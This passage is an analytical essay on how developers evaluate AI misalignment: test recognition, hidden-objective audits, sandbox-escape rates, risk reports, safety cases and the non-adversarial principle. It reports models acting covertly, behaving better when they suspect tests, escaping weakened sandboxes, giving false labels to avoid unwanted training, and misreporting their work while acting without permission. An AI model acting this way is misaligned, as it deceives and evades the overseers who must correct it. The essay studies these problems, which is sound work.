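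*p* ≤ 3 / ((1 − *s*)*n*)

With 10,000 clean tests and *s* = 0.9, the bound rises from 300 failures in a million to 3,000. With *s* = 0.999, only ten informative tests remain, and a failure rate of 26% would be compatible with them. The testers don't know *s*, either. They can count how often the model writes that it suspects a test, but it may suspect one without writing so. (The same model might also take some real tasks for tests and behave well on those, which would make it safer than the formula suggests.)

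In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about a written set of rules against deception before acting. Across 26 kinds of test, the share of runs in which it acted covertly, for instance by hiding relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. Interventions on this reasoning showed that the model acted covertly less often when it was aware of being tested and more often when it was unaware. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better recognition of tests, and 0.4% probably underestimates the rate in ordinary use.

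Another 2025 study, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* by Joe Needham and colleagues, asked models directly to score how likely a transcript was to come from a test rather than real use. It used 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a test a higher score than a real transcript 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the human comparison group.

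Newer models seem to suspect tests more often. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, its June 2026 report on the model's tests, Anthropic says the model voiced awareness of being evaluated significantly more than earlier models did. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the models' behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

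That matters for one of the most encouraging results in the November release. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox it had deliberately weakened, and most of them could be solved only by escaping. It counted how often each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

| Model | Scenarios in which it used them |
| --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
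| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The last two models differ by about four scenarios, which is too few to be meaningful. The fall from 39% to 3.1% is far too large to be due to chance. It could reflect a real change in the model's dispositions, but getting better at recognizing an artificial sandbox would produce the same figures, and both may have happened.

Researchers have some ways to tell whether a model behaves well only because it suspects a test. They can compare runs in which the model voices suspicion with runs in which it doesn't, though the scenarios may differ in other respects. They can also suppress the internal activity that accompanies thoughts of being tested. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model misbehaved more in some cases. Records of real work avoid much of the problem of suspicion, but reviewers can find only failures that have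 already happened. Help Net Security lists reviews of internal transcripts among the evidence that Anthropic uses alongside its tests.

### Audits for a planted objective

Another way to judge a testing method is to plant a problem and see whether people find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model on invented documents about the flaws of reward models, the programs that score answers during training. One document might claim that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, even when the result is odd. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws. It also exploited others that it had seen only in the documents, so it had apparently learned the general aim of getting high scores from reward models. They also trained it not to reveal this aim.

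Four teams had three days to investigate the model without knowing its objective or how Marks's group had trained it. Three teams had access to the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the data, tried unusual prompts, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the answers, and it failed. Most companies that buy access to a model have the same limited access as the fourth team.

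Success in three attempts out of four is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. Suppose there is a 5% chance (an invented figure) that training gave a model a harmful hidden objective, and that auditors never raise a false alarm. A clean audit lowers that chance to 1.3% if auditors detect three quarters of such objectives, but only to 4.1% if they detect 19%.

Later experiments replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can repeat an audit many times. Anthropic reported in July 2025 that its auditing agent found the objective of Marks's model in 13% of attempts, or 42% when another agent pooled the findings of many attempts. *AuditBench*, from 2026, contains 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as a secret loyalty to a country. The planting method greatly affected how easily agents found a behaviour. They found it more easily in models trained on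 invented documents than in models trained on examples of the behaviour, and further training not to confess made it harder still to find.

So the detection rate depends on how the objective got there, and auditors don't know that if nobody planted it. An accidental objective may leave no tell-tale documents in the training data. It may also be a collection of habits that appear in different circumstances rather than one coherent aim. The four teams knew there was something to find, whereas auditors of a commercial model have to decide when to stop looking. A model much more capable than the 2025 one might also recognise that it is being audited.

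### Why Anthropic rates the risk as low

Anthropic sums up its evidence about misalignment in a rating of the risk of catastrophic harm. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised the rating from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. The rating stayed at low in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 in September and in the assessment of Mythos 5.2 in November.

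Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) explains the reasoning behind the rating and makes eight claims. Misalignment is "pervasive" if it appears across a wide range of situations and "context-dependent" if it appears only in some.

| Claim, in shortened form | What it concerns |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | the model's abilities |
| 2. Known misalignment will do little expected harm | the model's character |
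| 3. Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | the model's character |
| 4. Unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment will do little expected harm | mostly the model's character |
| 5. Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | the surroundings |
| 6. Safeguards are *somewhat* likely to prevent catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment | the surroundings |
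| 7. The analysis of threats is sufficient | the argument itself |
| 8. The risk that somebody deliberately engineers misalignment is low | people and their access |

The cautious wording of claim 6 puts a lot of weight on claim 3. To illustrate with invented numbers, let the chance of unknown pervasive misalignment be 1%, and let the safeguards prevent a resulting catastrophe 60% of the time. The remaining risk is

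0.01 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.4%

If the chance of such misalignment were actually 20%, the same safeguards would leave a risk of 8%. So for this kind of misalignment, the low rating depends mainly on evidence about the model's character, which a model can make unreliable if it recognises tests.

Anthropic supports claim 3 with four arguments: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately harmful training, the particular training these models received, and its alignment assessment. It words two of the conclusions as "somewhat unlikely" and two as "unlikely", and combines them to conclude that pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Combining weaker arguments this way is sound if they could fail separately. These overlap somewhat, because what Anthropic knows about its earlier models also comes largely from alignment assessments. If all of those assessments missed the same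 thing, the first and fourth arguments would fail together. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

It also contains Claude's review of the assessment. When Claude points out a specific mistake, that is useful because a person can check it. Claude's agreement is much weaker evidence, because in 2026 Claude judges often gave false labels when the truth would have led to training they apparently opposed.

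For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic described only what had changed since August. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi reports that the model had stronger covert capabilities, which bears on claim 1, and that its general progress weakened claims 3 and 4. Anthropic left the other claims unchanged and kept the rating because it judged that the evidence had been more than sufficient. thezvi tentatively agrees, but worries that this method favours old arguments, since small changes can be dismissed at each release while nobody re-examines their combined effect.

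A dispute over another rating in the same system card shows why the burden of proof matters. Anthropic had set a threshold for AI systems that double its pace of AI research, and judged that Mythos 5.2 did not reach it. A few days earlier, METR had estimated the speed-up at Anthropic as 1.88 times, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. The estimate was for a somewhat different internal model, but thezvi argues that with such an interval Anthropic could not rule out a doubling. The day after the release, Anthropic acknowledged in an investor filing that it had met the threshold, because of what it expects from future models. Evidence can be too weak to show whether a model is above or below a threshold, and a developer who must demonstrate safety has to show that it is below.

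### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases

Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already put that burden on the developer. They use safety cases, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four kinds of argument that a safety case for AI could use:

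- the system is unable to cause a catastrophe
- control measures would stop it
- it is trustworthy despite being able to do harm
- credible AI advisers judge it safe, an argument for much more powerful systems

Only the third is directly about the model's character. The fourth moves the question to the character of the advisers.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration, and admits it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

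The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's initial guidelines cover both the model and its surroundings. For the model, they recommend that developers clean up their training data, penalise models that exploit flaws in their tasks, and track whether models recognise tests, with thresholds that block further progress. For the surroundings, they recommend attacking the sandbox with partly trained versions of the model, storing transcripts so that nobody can alter them, and using monitors that can pause a run automatically.

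If a model is blocked for recognizing tests too often, its developers have a reason to want a low measured rate. They could get one by training the model not to mention its suspicions, which would remove the evidence that it still recognizes tests. To partly guard against this, OpenAI advises in another guideline that developers hide the model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, so that training doesn't teach the model to disguise it.

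The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model inside or outside the company. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi doubts whether they would be enough, but thinks fully implementing them would be a very large improvement on current practice.

### Evidence about the model and about its surroundings

Claims about the model's surroundings have a practical advantage because people can test them by attacking those surroundings, and a sandbox does not behave differently when unobserved. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that OpenAI tested its monitoring systems in October 2026 against recorded and simulated incidents in which advanced agents tried to evade or disable them. Such tests need attackers at least as skilled as the model. If the attackers are also models, a deliberately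 weak attempt would make the defences look better than they are.

Evidence about a model's surroundings also applies only where those surroundings exist. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, and that Fable's stricter cybersecurity and biology safeguards allow Anthropic to offer it to everyone. A test of those safeguards is not evidence about Mythos. Evidence about the shared model's character would apply to both, and to a copy running on a customer's computer without a sandbox.

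OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company cannot yet fully rely on alignment during training, so it depends more on sandboxes and monitoring and gives frontier models no live internet access. It says alignment and system-level controls become more important as a model gets wider access in deployment. OpenAI therefore relies more on the model's character just as the model gains access that lets it do more damage. That is sensible if the earlier stages produce evidence about character, but a model that behaves well for months in a closed environment may do so because it has no opportunity to misbehave.

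Tests of character can still justify stopping a release. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse than its predecessor in tests. It was more often dishonest about what it had or hadn't done, and it pressed ahead without asking for permission. If a model deceives people even when it may suspect a test, its developer has learned something, whether or not the test resembles deployment. Developers need to assume that resemblance when they treat a clean result as evidence that a model can be trusted.

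Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have since proposed that every company should have to show adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set capability threshold. They want the criteria for the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the model. They suggest measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. However, outsiders cannot verify the perplexity values OpenAI has published, and OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that such values are hard to compare between companies. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce it.

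### The non-adversarial principle

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first AI alignment researchers, has a more basic objection to designs that treat the model as an adversary. In *Non-adversarial principle*, an entry on the website Arbital, he proposes that an advanced AI should be designed so that it is never in conflict with its operators. He argues that if a system would defeat its safeguards whenever it could, its builders have already made a mistake, even if the safeguards hold. They are paying for computing power that the system uses to search for ways to defeat their own safeguards. In his view, they should find out why the system would do this and build it differently.

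For a single system, the argument comes down to two conditions:

harm by defeating safeguards requires (the system *would*) and (the system *could*)

Containment makes the second condition false, but this gets harder as models become more capable. Yudkowsky wants the first condition to be false, so that safety doesn't depend on the builders outthinking their AI. He regards safeguards as a backup for an AI that does not want to defeat them and ideally wants them to work.

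The principle also explains why a good sandbox provides little evidence about the model inside it. A model that would leave if it could behaves much like one that wouldn't leave. Their behavior differs only when there is a way out, as there was for OpenAI's test agents in July 2026. Anthropic's weakened sandbox is meant to create such an opening safely, and Mythos 5.2 still took it in 3.1% of scenarios. Under Yudkowsky's principle, that is a fault to correct in the model, and a stronger sandbox would not correct it.

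The usual reply is that the principle tells builders what to aim for but not how to know when they have succeeded. Nobody can yet verify that a large model wouldn't defeat its safeguards. Running *n* tests without a failure bounds the failure rate at 3/*n* at best, nobody knows how often audits detect accidental objectives, and a model can recognise both tests and audits. Until such verification is possible, an operator who drops the safeguards is relying on a property she cannot check. Keeping them sacrifices some speed and convenience if the model is trustworthy, but may prevent a disaster if it isn't. Organisations likewise keep access controls for staff who have passed vetting.

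This reply is persuasive for models that are already running, but weaker as a reason to build the next one. Safeguards that hold today's model may not hold a more capable model with the same dispositions, and a company that trusts its containment may feel less pressure to correct those dispositions. A builder who followed Yudkowsky strictly would stop whenever there was good evidence that a model would get around its safeguards. OpenAI came close to this when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in response to unfavorable evidence about the model's character.

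Altman and Brockman disagree with the principle for the opposite reason. They argue that people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if its abilities went far beyond what they can understand. If they are right, evidence about a model's character would not be enough by itself, because even a model that would not try to defeat its safeguards would still need people who can follow what it does.
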